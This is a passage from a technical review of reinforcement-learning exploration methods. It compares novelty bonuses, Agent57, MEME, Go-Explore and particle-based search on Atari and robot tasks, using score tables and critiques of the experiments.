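where η is a small step size. If the bonus makes the mixed policy earn less than the task policy, the bracket is negative and α rises. If neither has found any reward, the bracket is zero, so α stays put and the bonus can guide the agent. The two policies take turns at collecting experience, and the method estimates each one's return from the other's data, which works only while they behave similarly.

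Chen and colleagues first tried this in a small grid world. The agent received 1 point for every step it spent at a goal at the top, while dots in a corridor at the bottom changed position each episode and so stayed novel. Random network distillation drew the agent into the corridor, and that agent scored lower than one with no bonus. The agent trained with EIPO scored highest. Its α fell until the agent found the goal and rose afterwards.

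EIPO was then tested on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. Training lasted about 49 million frames on most games and twice as long on Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents used PPO, and EIPO took its bonus from random network distillation. EIPO also rescales the task reward to a standard size, so the table includes an agent with the ordinary bonus and the same rescaling.

| Game | No bonus | Bonus | Bonus, rescaled task reward | EIPO |
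|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,146 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Time Pilot | 19,545 | 9,181 | 21,409 | 21,039 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 48,303 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,859 | 4,929 |

Rescaling alone recovered most of the lost score on James Bond and Time Pilot, but on Elevator Action the constraint was needed. The choice of learner also mattered greatly on Elevator Action, where random network distillation raised the score with Rainbow but cut it by almost four-fifths with PPO.

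Across all 61 games, Chen and colleagues estimated how often a run of one method beats a run of another on the same game, counting ties as half. Random network distillation beat plain PPO 49% of the time. EIPO beat plain PPO 65% of the time (95% confidence interval 62% to 67%), and beat a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule 59% of the time. A fixed schedule can't suit every game, because α rose during training on most games but fell on some. On Carnival, a late fall in α came with a jump in score.

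It is less clear whether the constraint lowers scores on hard games. On the 30 games where the ordinary bonus beat plain PPO, EIPO's average score relative to PPO was 436, against 385 for the bonus. But almost all of both averages comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where PPO averaged 0.2 points and any success is thousands of times larger. The median over the same games was 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for the ordinary bonus, so the constraint may lower scores slightly where novelty helps.

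EIPO's gains also depend on the bonus it starts from, and they were less consistent with a curiosity bonus. On Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, so the curiosity bonus rewards dying, and EIPO only reduced the damage. On Enduro, EIPO could not turn the bonus off completely and scored poorly.

Even when the constraint works perfectly, it limits only how much task reward the agent gives up. Among policies with equal task reward, the agent still prefers the one that encounters the most novelty, so it keeps seeking novelty after it has solved the task.

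### Measuring novelty by what matters for reward

Another remedy is to change what counts as novel. Two rooms that differ only in the colour of their walls are different states to most bonuses, though the difference has no effect on reward. A bisimulation metric ignores such differences. For a given policy, it defines the distance between states s₁ and s₂ as

d(s₁, s₂) = c_R·|r₁ − r₂| + c_T·W(P₁, P₂)

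where r₁ and r₂ are the average next rewards, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of each next state, and W is the average distance between the next states when one pairs them as closely as possible. The constants c_R and c_T set the weight of each part, with c_T below 1. The two rooms are at distance 0 if they pay the same and lead to equivalent places.

This definition fails when reward is sparse. If every reward so far is zero, the first term is zero for every pair of states, the second shrinks to zero as well, and all states look the same. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) replaces the observed reward with a random draw from a learned prediction whose spread can never reach zero. Two independent draws with standard deviation σ differ by about 1.13σ on average, so the distances do not shrink to zero.

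This keeps the method running, but the noise carries no information about the task. Until the agent finds its first reward, the distances depend largely on the predictor's random draws, so the bonus does little to distinguish relevant places from irrelevant ones.

The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is the distance between s and the average of a batch of remembered states. With γ close to 1, moving from a state with Φ = 1 to one with Φ = 4 earns about 3, and moving back costs about 3. The agent cannot collect the bonus by going round in circles. For a fixed Φ, a bonus of this form leaves the best policy for the task unchanged, which an ordinary novelty bonus does not guarantee. In training, Φ changes as the networks learn, so the proof covers an idealised version of the agent.

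Liang and colleagues tested the method on six tasks in which a simulated robot arm works from camera images with visual distractions and sparse reward. Its best success rates were 98.4% at Push-back and 87.9% at Stick-pull, well above those of all the other methods, including the curiosity bonus. When they gave two of the other methods the same image representation, theirs still did best overall, so the bonus itself seems to help. Each result comes from only three runs.

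They also measured how much of a maze the agent visited in 100,000 steps, with ten runs for each of seven layouts. In one square maze, the agent covered 87% with the bonus, against 71% with the best rival and 42% with random network distillation. In the hardest maze, it covered 47% with the bonus and 46% with the best rival. The bonus spread the agent widely, but the mazes had no task reward, so these results are no evidence that the bonus keeps the agent on task.

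### Seeking errors in value predictions

An agent can drop novelty altogether and look for places where its value estimates are wrong. The error after one step, called the temporal-difference error, is

δ = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which compares the agent's estimate with the reward it received plus its estimate for the next state. In June 2025, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, trained one policy to earn task reward and a second to find large errors, whether positive or negative. An unfamiliar room that the agent correctly values at 0 produces no error, so the second policy has no reason to go there.

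This is closer to task-value exploration than any novelty bonus is, but it does not exactly match the value of information, because the agent may explore to correct an error about an action it would never choose, even after the correction.

Earlier attempts at this idea were unstable, and Griesbach and D'Eramo made three changes:

- At each step, both policies propose an action. The agent usually takes the one with the larger advantage over the other by its own policy's standard, and picks almost evenly when the advantages are similar. The data then stay close enough to both policies for each to learn from.
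- The second policy seeks the largest single error on a path, discounted by its distance, instead of the sum of errors. Fifty errors of 0.1 add up to 5, so a policy that maximises the sum may wander about to avoid a goal that would end the episode with one error of 1.
- The network that predicts future errors receives a summary of the current value estimates, because the errors change whenever those estimates do.

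They added the method to two standard algorithms for continuous control, soft actor-critic and TD3, and tested it in eight environments with three kinds of reward and 20 runs each. Dense reward is given for every step towards the goal, while sparse reward is given only at the goal. Adverse reward is sparse reward with a penalty for every action, so an agent may learn to do nothing.

The method made little difference when reward was dense, helped somewhat when it was sparse, and helped a lot when it was adverse. On a pendulum task with adverse reward, no run of plain soft actor-critic reached the goal. The results were weaker with TD3, and on a hopping robot the method brought no improvement even with difficult rewards. It also roughly doubles the computation.

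In all of these environments, random actions or a lucky starting position occasionally lead to a reward. Without these rewards, an agent that predicts 0 everywhere would make no errors, and so would have nothing to seek. Griesbach and D'Eramo make no claims about very sparse reward, so they did not compare their method with novelty bonuses.

Random rewards might trap this agent, although random images do not. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance and ends the episode, the best prediction is 0.5, and even an agent that has learned this is wrong by 0.5 every time.

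## Agent57: choosing how much novelty to seek

In March 2020, Agent57 became the first agent to score above the average human on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It seeks novelty, but it decides how much to seek by measuring how much task reward each degree of novelty-seeking earns. Its success could mean that the hardest games require a novelty bonus, or that a bonus works well as long as task reward controls its weight. Tests of the agent without its bonus, and with its parts removed one at a time, give some evidence on both explanations.

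### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

Agent57 took its bonus from an agent that the same group at DeepMind had published a month earlier in *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020). The group wanted to fix a weakness of bonuses that fade. Once the bonus for a room is gone, the agent has no incentive to return, even if the only way to somewhere new leads through that room. They therefore made the bonus start afresh in every episode.

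The agent turns each screen x into a short list of numbers, f(x). It trains f by predicting which action led from one screen to the next, so f tends to leave out whatever the agent's actions don't affect. During an episode it stores these lists in a memory, which it empties before the next episode. The within-episode bonus compares the current screen with its ten nearest neighbours in the memory:

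r_episodic = 1 / (√(Σ K) + c)

K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

Here d is the distance between the current list and a stored one, d_m is the typical distance to a near neighbour, and ε and c are both 0.001. K is 1 for an identical screen and about 0.001 for one at the typical distance, so the sum is roughly a count of earlier visits to the current screen in the same episode. The bonus is about 9.9 if all ten neighbours are at the typical distance, about 1 if one of them is identical to the current screen, and about 0.5 if four are.

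The agent then multiplies this by a slower signal of lifetime novelty:

i = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

α = 1 + (error − average error) / standard deviation of the error

The error comes from random network distillation and is large for screens the agent has rarely trained on. A screen with an error two standard deviations above average triples the bonus. A familiar screen has a multiplier of 1, the minimum, so the bonus does not fade to zero however long the agent trains. A room the agent has entered in thousands of episodes still earns the full within-episode bonus in the next one.

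Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the bonus without any task reward in randomly generated mazes whose walls changed colour at every step. The agent learned to follow each branch to its end and then backtrack. When they replaced f with an untrained random function, the agent only learned to avoid the walls, because moving back and forth between two places was enough to produce endless new screens. An agent with random network distillation alone did no better. Learning what its actions affect protects the agent from some forms of the noisy-television problem, but not all. In the game Pitfall!, the researchers suspected that the on-screen timer was a source of false novelty.

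### A family of policies

Because this bonus never disappears, an agent trained on it would always be partly distracted from the task. Never Give Up therefore learns 32 policies at once, each with its own reward:

r_j = e + β_j·i

The bonus weight β_j ranges from 0 to 0.3. A single network estimates action values for all the policies and takes the choice of policy as an input. The policy with weight 0 pursues only task reward, but it can use what the shared network has learned from the exploring policies.

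The experimenters built the agent on R2D2, a strong Atari agent that remembers earlier screens. R2D2 collects experience from 256 copies of the game and explores by epsilon-greedy. They ran R2D2 with and without bonuses for 35 billion frames, or more than 18 years of continuous play. All the agents in the table use the same learning rule.

| Game | Human | No bonus | Random network distillation | Never Give Up, one policy | Never Give Up, 32 policies |
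|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,800 | 2,300 | 10,400 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | 6,500 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 69,600 | 32,500 | 19,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.7 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 838 | 816 | 864 | 533 |
| Beam Rider | 16,900 | 111,100 | 85,700 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation did as well as the full method. On Pitfall!, where the agent crossed 14 rooms before it found its first reward, only the agents with the within-episode bonus scored.

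The single policy always pursues the bonus, and it failed completely at Pong. When the agent learned 32 policies, the one without a bonus played Pong well but scored lower than plain R2D2 on Breakout and Beam Rider. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that learning about the bonus interfered with learning about the task in the shared network.

### Separate networks and a bandit

Never Give Up beat the human baseline on 51 of the 57 games. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) made three main changes to it in *Agent57*.

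First, they split the value estimate between two networks:

Q_j(s, a) = Q_e(s, a) + β_j·Q_i(s, a)

One network learns only from task reward and the other only from the bonus. A simple test shows why this helps. An agent starts in a room that is empty except for a coin, and the episode ends with a reward of 1 when it takes the coin. The policy without a bonus should walk straight to the coin, while a policy with a large bonus weight should avoid it and visit everywhere else. As the experimenters raised the largest bonus weight, the single network became worse at fetching the coin, while the two networks were far less affected.

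Second, they added a bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. Never Give Up gives every policy the same share of the experience. In Agent57, the bandit chooses a policy at the start of each episode, and with it a bonus weight and a discount factor. Half of the time it chooses at random. Otherwise it takes the policy with the highest value of

m_j + √(1/n_j)

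where m_j is the average task reward per episode that policy j has earned recently, and n_j is the number of recent episodes in which it was used. The second term favours policies with few recent trials. The bandit ignores older episodes because the policies keep changing.

Suppose there are only two policies, with bonus weights of 0.3 and 0. The task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a distant goal, and the bandit uses data from the last 20 episodes.

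| Stage | Weight 0.3: episodes, average reward, total | Weight 0: episodes, average reward, total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward found yet | 10, 0, 0.32 | 10, 0, 0.32 | tie |
| Exploring policy finds the goal | 10, 0.3, 0.62 | 10, 0, 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Task policy has learned the route | 15, 0.6, 0.86 | 5, 1.0, 1.45 | 0 |
| Later | 5, 0.6, 1.05 | 15, 1.0, 1.26 | 0 |

The exploring policy earns less in the end because it sometimes wanders off and runs out of time. The bandit then switches to the policy without a bonus, but it still uses the exploring policy in about a quarter of the episodes because some of its choices are random.

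The first row matters most when reward is sparse. Until some policy finds reward, the bandit has no basis for ranking the policies, so it spreads the episodes evenly, even if one policy is getting closer to finding reward.

The third change was to train on sequences of 160 decisions instead of 80, which helps the agent connect an action to a result that comes much later.

### Results on 57 games

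Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play, to pass it on all 57. The last was Skiing, in which the player learns the result, including penalties for missed gates, only at the end of the run. The agent needed a very high discount factor for this game, and Agent57's go up to 0.9999, compared with 0.997 for Never Give Up.

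The table shows average scores for Agent57 and for agents that lack some of its parts. R2D2 with the bandit has no novelty bonus, so its bandit chooses only the discount factor.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye | Skiing | Surround |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 69,571 | −4,337 | 6.5 |
| R2D2 with the bandit | 3,000 | 0 | 40,700 | −3,851 | 10.0 |
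| Never Give Up | 19,094 | 15,334 | 100,314 | −24,271 | −9.3 |
| Never Give Up with separate networks | 11,540 | 15,195 | 63,953 | −19,818 | 9.8 |
| Never Give Up with the bandit | 7,620 | 2,980 | 43,823 | −4,052 | −7.6 |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | 18,756 | 79,716 | −4,203 | 9.5 |

Separate networks fixed the agent's poor performance on Surround, and the bandit fixed it on Skiing. In Surround, two players try to trap each other. The experimenters think the exploring policy learns to lose points in this game because each new round brings new screens. A single network could not learn this behaviour and good play at the same time.

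Removing the separate networks from Agent57 lowered its average score on the 10 games used for these tests by more than 20%, with each game's score capped at the human level. The longer training sequences helped most on Solaris, where Agent57 scored 44,200 with them and 17,254 without.

These scores make the agents look somewhat better than they are, because each is the highest point that the average over several runs reached during training, and the games had no sticky actions. The runs also varied widely. Never Give Up's 19,094 on Montezuma's Revenge has a standard deviation of 12,628 over three runs, and the same agent had averaged about 10,400 in the original work. Agent57 beat the human score on Skiing by only 134 points, and its score had a standard deviation of 608.

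The "human baseline" is also a modest standard, based on people with about two hours of practice. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead compares agents with human world records, and Agent57 averages 76.26% by that measure.

### MEME: the same bonus with a faster learner

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, kept Never Give Up's bonus and the bandit but rebuilt most of the learning algorithm. Their agent, MEME, passed the human baseline on all 57 games in 390 million frames (about 75 days of play), one two-hundredth of what Agent57 needed. The saving on individual games ranged from 9-fold to 721-fold, with a median of 35-fold.

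| Game | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion | MEME, 200 million | MEME, 1 billion | MEME, 1 billion, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 200 | 8,666 | 2,863 | 12,437 | 9,429 |
| Pitfall! | 274 | 13,655 | 574 | 46,735 | 7,821 |
| Private Eye | 5,728 | 79,348 | 64,145 | 100,799 | 100,775 |
| Skiing | −25,261 | −4,289 | −3,402 | −3,273 | −3,306 |

Most of MEME's changes help information about reward spread faster:

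- Every policy trains on the experience of all 16 policies. In Agent57, each policy trained only on its own episodes.
- The training targets come from the current network and not from an outdated copy. To keep this stable, the agent skips updates that would push an estimate too far from the old copy's.
- The learning rule carries a reward back over more steps, including steps where the agent's action was only nearly the best by its own estimates.

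Going back to targets from the old copy, without the limit on updates, hurt performance more than any other removal. This fits the suspicion that slow learning from rare success held back bootstrapped DQN on Montezuma's Revenge. With much the same way of exploring, a better learner raised the score from 200 after a billion frames to 12,437.

With sticky actions, MEME passed the human baseline on all 57 games after 505 million frames. Its Pitfall! result is fragile, though. The mean score over five runs was 7,821 with a standard deviation of 16,816, which suggests that one run earned nearly all of the points.

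*Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) simplified the bonus in MEME, replacing the two multiplied signals with a single novelty signal that has a long memory. The resulting agent scored above the human baseline on all eight hard games tested. It could not solve Montezuma's Revenge when the novelty signal used only within-episode memory.

It is unclear whether any agent from 2025 or 2026 has matched MEME across the full set of games. LBC, from 2023, scores slightly higher than Agent57 relative to world records, with an average of 76.67%, but an agent can have a higher average without beating the human baseline on every game. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) still used MEME as a comparison, but after 200 million frames, when MEME is above the human baseline on only 54 games.

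General-purpose models have not overtaken specialised agents in this area either. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained on a single game ranked first on 14 of 16 games against models that work with both images and text. But each test lasted only 30 seconds, too short to show much about exploration.

### Whether the hard games required a novelty bonus

R2D2 with the bandit is the best evidence on whether the games needed a novelty bonus, because it had Agent57's learning rule but no bonus. It beat the human baseline on 54 of the 57 games, all except Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. It also outscored Agent57 on 44 games, although many of the differences were small. The bonus was therefore unnecessary for most games and probably slightly lowered scores on many.

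On the other three games the bonus made a large difference, but only in comparison with R2D2, which explores by dithering, or taking random actions, at a different rate in each copy of the game. The published tests of Agent57 and MEME don't include an agent that explores only through its uncertainty about value. The results show that these three games need something better than random actions, and that a novelty bonus is good enough.

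Kapturowski and colleagues tried adding a form of posterior sampling to MEME. During training, MEME randomly switches off parts of its network, so each combination of active parts gives a slightly different value estimate. They kept one combination for a whole episode, or for 100 steps, much as bootstrapped DQN follows one head. This helped a little on some games, but not enough to justify the extra complexity. They suspected that the agent's strong novelty bonus left little room for improvement, and that the method might help more without one. They did not report testing this, so the experiment shows only that value uncertainty adds little on top of a novelty bonus.

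### How far task reward controls the exploration

The alternative reading is that Agent57 succeeds because task reward controls its novelty-seeking. This describes the design well, since the bandit learns only from task reward. On Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, the policies that got the most reward early in training had large bonus weights and low discount factors, while the best policies later on had smaller weights and higher discount factors.

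The ablations give this reading only limited support, because the bandit chooses the bonus weight and the discount factor together. No experiment fixed the discount factor and let the bandit choose only the weight. On Skiing, R2D2 with the bandit used no bonus and still did better than Agent57, so the gain there probably came from the discount factor. The fix for Surround came from the separate networks.

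On the games where novelty matters most, the bandit made no clear difference. Without it, the agent with separate networks scored higher on Montezuma's Revenge and lower on Pitfall! and Private Eye, but most of these differences were smaller than the spread between runs. This makes sense because a bandit that learns from task reward gets little feedback when reward is rare.

The bandit also has only partial control over novelty seeking during training. Half of its choices are random, and about half of the 32 policies have bonus weights above 0.15, which is half the maximum. So even after the policy without a bonus has become the best, Agent57 still uses one of these higher weights in about a quarter of its training episodes. EIPO's constraint also keeps the agent seeking novelty after it has solved the task.

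The bandit scores a policy by the reward it has recently earned, whereas the value of information depends on how much an observation could improve later choices. So an exploring policy that finds a better route but earns little reward itself gets no credit for the discovery.

### Behaviour at evaluation

These agents sometimes keep seeking novelty during evaluation, but Never Give Up's reported scores come from the policy with a novelty bonus weight of 0. In many games the choice of policy hardly matters because all the policies end up playing nearly the same way. In Ice Hockey, however, the exploring policy moves around the rink looking for new positions and doesn't try to score.

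On Montezuma's Revenge, the policy with the largest bonus weight scored higher than the policy without a bonus, even after training. To score above about 16,000, the agent has to reach the second level, which requires steps that earn no immediate reward and sometimes cannot be undone. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that the policy without a bonus would need to learn from very distant rewards to adopt what the exploring policy had found.

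In evaluation, the bandit in Agent57 and MEME chooses the policy with the highest recent task reward, which may still have a novelty bonus weight above zero. On H.E.R.O., Agent57's best policy generally had a large bonus weight throughout training. A developer who wanted these agents to stop seeking novelty after training could restrict them to the policy with weight 0, but the agents would lose some score on games like H.E.R.O.

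## Go-Explore and search that returns to earlier states

Agent57 seeks novelty while it learns to play, but Go-Explore, which a team at Uber AI Labs announced in November 2018, explores first. It searches the game for new places without training a policy, then trains a policy on task reward to match or beat the best routes it found. Its scores on Montezuma's Revenge were more than three times the previous record, but it had help that other agents lacked. In May 2026, a successor from Google Research raised the scores again with a search that puts task reward first and uses novelty only to break ties.

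### How novelty seekers lose their way

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, use the term "detachment" for one weakness of fading bonuses. Suppose an agent explores half of one maze, then wanders into another and explores all of it. The path back to the unexplored half no longer earns a bonus because it is familiar, and the network may also have forgotten the way. Never Give Up was built to fix the first of these problems, the lost bonus.

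A second problem, which they call derailment, is that random actions can keep an agent from getting back to the frontier. Agents usually explore by adding random actions to their current behavior, and they do this on the way to the frontier as well as once they reach it. Random actions may have kept bootstrapped DQN from returning to the first key in the same way. The longer the route, the more of its experience the agent spends failing to return to the frontier.

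### An archive of places to start from

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, and it always returns to one of them before it explores. To keep the archive small, it groups similar screens into cells. In the simplest version, it shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey, and screens that then look identical belong to the same cell. The search repeats four steps:

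1. It picks a cell from the archive at random, with a higher probability for promising cells, such as those it has seldom visited.
2. It returns to that cell by loading a saved copy of the game's state.
3. It makes 100 random decisions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time, so an action typically lasts about 20 decisions.
4. It adds each new cell to the archive, with the route, the score and the saved state. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old record.

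*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of Go-Explore that gives each cell the weight 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of exploration runs that have visited it. The search therefore picks a cell with n = 0 ten times as often as one with n = 99.

This is almost the same square-root rule as in the count bonus of 2016, so Go-Explore explores for novelty. But the count only determines where the search starts and is never used as a reward, so no network has to learn to pursue it. Task reward plays a smaller part in the search, which uses it mainly to choose between two routes to the same cell.

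### Training backward from the end of a route

The search produces a list of joystick moves that works only if the game behaves exactly as it did during the search. To get a policy that works despite randomness in the game, the Uber team used the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen had published in 2018 for learning from a human demonstration.

The agent starts training from a saved state near the end of the route, where the last reward is close. PPO trains the agent until it scores at least as much from there as the route did. The starting point then moves slightly earlier, and the process repeats until the agent can play from the beginning of the game. Reward is no longer sparse in practice, because the agent has to learn only a short new stretch at a time.

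The policy has to match the route's score but can make different moves. PPO also discounts later rewards, so the agent tends to drop wasted moves such as dead ends. Training from a single route succeeded in only 40% of attempts, while training from ten routes found by different searches succeeded in all five attempts.

### Scores with and without knowledge of the game

When Go-Explore used shrunken screen images to group states into cells, 57 of 100 searches finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 1.2 billion frames. The trained policies averaged 43,763 points with sticky actions, compared with 34,900 for expert players. The expert average is itself far above the usual human reference score.

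Ecoffet and colleagues then defined cells by the player's position, the room, the level and the keys the player was holding, which they read from the screen with small hand-written programs. The search found 238 rooms on average, and the policies averaged 666,474 points, about 15 times the earlier average. The policies had been trained only on routes to the end of the third level, but they solved about 50 levels on average because later levels are almost copies of the third. The best game, played without a time limit, scored 18 million points.

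Knowledge of the game mattered even more on Pitfall!, which has only 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms. Go-Explore found 22 rooms and no reward when it used shrunken screens as cells, probably because many rooms look alike. When the cells recorded position and room instead, it found every room, and the trained policies averaged 59,494 points.

A novelty search therefore depends heavily on what its designer counts as a new place. In Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys also directly affect the score, so these cells made the search more relevant to the task as well as more precise.

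### The dispute over resets and randomness

Stanley and Clune (2018) first announced an average score of over 400,000 points in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. Critics objected that this figure relied on knowledge of the game and that the final tests did not use sticky actions. Their main objection was that the search needed the ability to reset the game to an earlier state. Random network distillation had achieved its score without such resets and with sticky actions throughout training.

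In the Uber team's original tests, the only randomness was a random number of idle steps at the start. To address the objection about sticky actions, the team tested the same policies with sticky actions in December 2018, then repeated the policy training with sticky actions switched on.

| Game and type of cell | Idle steps only | Sticky actions, same policies | Sticky actions, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
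| Montezuma's Revenge, shrunken screens | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, game knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall!, game knowledge | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

(The announcement gives 19,540 and 72,543 the other way round, which must be a slip, since the policies without game knowledge had scored only 35,410 in the easier test.)

The original policies had clearly relied on the game being predictable. Retraining restored nearly all of the score in two cases and 60% in the third, so most of what the search had found was still useful in a less predictable game.

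In response to the objection about resets, Stanley and Clune argued that many real systems, such as robots, will train in a simulator anyway. If only the final policy has to handle randomness, they saw no reason to forbid a predictable, resettable simulator during the search. They proposed separate benchmarks for problems with randomness during training and those with randomness only in the final test. They acknowledged that they had not tested Go-Explore on the first kind, where random network distillation held the record.

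A search in a deterministic simulator can also find routes that no policy could follow reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a busy highway with a bridge over it. The search will eventually find a way to run between the cars, and it will prefer this to the bridge because it is shorter. If traffic is unpredictable, no policy can learn to run across safely, and the search may not have kept a route over the bridge. More varied routes would help, but Ecoffet and colleagues left open how common such problems are.

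The reply is convincing for a developer who has a good simulator. But Go-Explore's scores are still not comparable with those of novelty bonuses, because an agent without resets has to learn how to return to each place it explores from, and Go-Explore uses resets to skip that learning.

### Returning without a reset

The 2020 work tested whether Go-Explore could succeed without resets. In this version, a policy learns to travel to any cell in the archive. It follows the best route found so far, cell by cell, and earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches the next cell or one of the nine after that. On arrival, it either acts at random or picks further cells as goals. The policy discovered more than four times as many new cells by picking goals as by acting at random, because it could reuse skills such as getting past a particular obstacle.

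The table shows the average scores from that work, all with sticky actions in the final test.

| Cells | Way of returning | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken screens | Reset | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Game knowledge | Reset | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Game knowledge | Learned policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Go-Explore without resets still scored far higher than earlier agents, so resets do not explain all of its success. But its score on Montezuma's Revenge was only about 6% of the score with resets, although it was still rising when training stopped. Ecoffet and colleagues did not test a learned return with shrunken screens, so these results do not show how well Go-Explore does without either advantage.

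The shrunken-screen version finally scored on Pitfall! because the search now adjusted its cells as it went. It regularly tried different image sizes and numbers of grey shades on a sample of recent screens, and kept the setting with the highest value of

H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells the setting produces, T is a target number, and H measures from 0 to 1 how evenly the screens are spread over the cells. A setting that hits the target with perfectly even cells gets 1. One that produces twice as many equally even cells gets 0.71.

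A test with a simulated robot arm compares Go-Explore more directly with a novelty bonus. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and only success earned a reward. Using resets to earlier states, Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves within 20 million frames. PPO with a count bonus based on the same cells found no reward in 2 billion frames, and it never learned to grasp reliably. Both methods defined novelty the same way, so the failure came from how the bonus agent pursued it. But the bonus agent had no resets, so the test does not show how much of Go-Explore's advantage came from the resets.

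### Particles, clones and rollback

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, replace the archive with a population of copies of the game, which they call particles. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty, needs no cells and can search with sticky actions switched on. On Montezuma's Revenge, it runs four groups of 32 particles:

1. Each particle picks a random action and mostly holds it for 5 to 15 decisions. It stops early if it earns a reward or loses a life.
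2. The search saves the state of every surviving particle, with its score and a link to the saved state it came from.
3. In each group, the winner is the surviving particle with the highest total task reward. If several are level, the one in the least familiar state wins. The search measures this by the error of random network distillation.
4. Particles that lost a life become clones of the winner. The other survivors carry on from where they are.
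5. If the whole group has died, each particle rolls back one to three saved states and tries again from there.
6. After 10 to 20 rounds, every particle in the group moves to the winner's state. Any group whose best score is below the overall best moves to the leading particle's state.

So a particle with 500 points in a familiar room ranks above one with 400 points in a room that no particle has seen. A large enough novelty bonus could reverse that order, but here novelty never makes up for a lower score.

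Mhammedi and Cohan illustrate the value of cloning with an artificial tree. One long path leads to the deepest point. At every junction along this path, one branch continues it and the other enters a trap, where four of every six branches are dead ends. A single explorer choosing at random stays on the path through 20 junctions about once in a million attempts.

Suppose instead that many particles explore at once, and clones of random survivors replace those that hit a dead end. Let x be the share of particles on the right path. At the next junction, half of them stay on it and half enter a trap alive. Of the particles already in traps, one third survive. Survivors therefore make up x + (1 − x)/3 of the population, and after cloning the share on the right path is

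x′ = (x/2) / (x + (1 − x)/3) = 3x / (2 + 4x).

The share starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, then 0.375, then 0.32, but never below 0.25. A large enough population is therefore very unlikely to lose the path, and the number of particles needed grows only with the logarithm of the path's length.

This works because particles that take a wrong turn in the tree soon die. In Montezuma's Revenge, many wrong turns only lead back to familiar rooms, where a particle can survive indefinitely, so the search needs another way to tell good survivors from bad ones.

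### Scores and later results

Mhammedi and Cohan ran 100 searches on each of three games, with 400 million frames per search on Montezuma's Revenge and 600 million on the others. They then trained policies with the backward algorithm. The last column gives the results for Go-Explore's policies with shrunken screens.

| Game | Search, average | Policy, average | Policy, worst to best run | Go-Explore |
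|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 98,249 | 196,312 | 130,501 to 263,111 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall! | 54,440 | 101,972 | 97,090 to 105,589 | 6,954 |
| Venture | 5,012 | 6,436 | 4,743 to 9,357 | 2,281 |

Even the worst policy run on each game scored far higher than Go-Explore without game knowledge, and than MEME, which has no resets. But Mhammedi and Cohan copied the other methods' scores from the original papers, and read one set off a graph. The comparison is also not matched, because the methods differ in their learners, their amount of experience and their access to resets.

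Go-Explore with game knowledge still scores almost nine times as high as Go-With-Uncertainty on Montezuma's Revenge and about the same on Pitfall!. It is unclear whether any later method without game knowledge has outscored Go-With-Uncertainty. Wayfarer, Lintunen and Machado's agent, scores far lower on Montezuma's Revenge but uses no resets. *TopoExplore* (July 2026) builds on Go-Explore's deterministic search and reads the room, level and keys from the game's memory, so its scores would belong with those that use game knowledge.

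Go-With-Uncertainty also solved simulated robot tasks with sparse reward. Policies that saw only camera images opened a door with a robot hand in 98.1% of trials and moved a ball to a target in 95.2%. A four-legged robot reached its goal in a large maze in 96.1% of trials.

### How much novelty matters when it only breaks ties

Because reward is so rare in these games, most particles have the same score most of the time. Novelty therefore determines nearly every winner, even though it is the second criterion. Mhammedi and Cohan note that uncertainty is often the main criterion when reward is sparse.

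They tested this on Montezuma's Revenge by removing the uncertainty signal and picking the winner at random among the surviving particles. This version never finished the first level in eight runs. That is strong evidence that survival and cloning are not enough, but weaker evidence about novelty alone because, as they describe the change, the random choice also ignored task reward. A cleaner test would still pick the highest-scoring particle and break ties at random.

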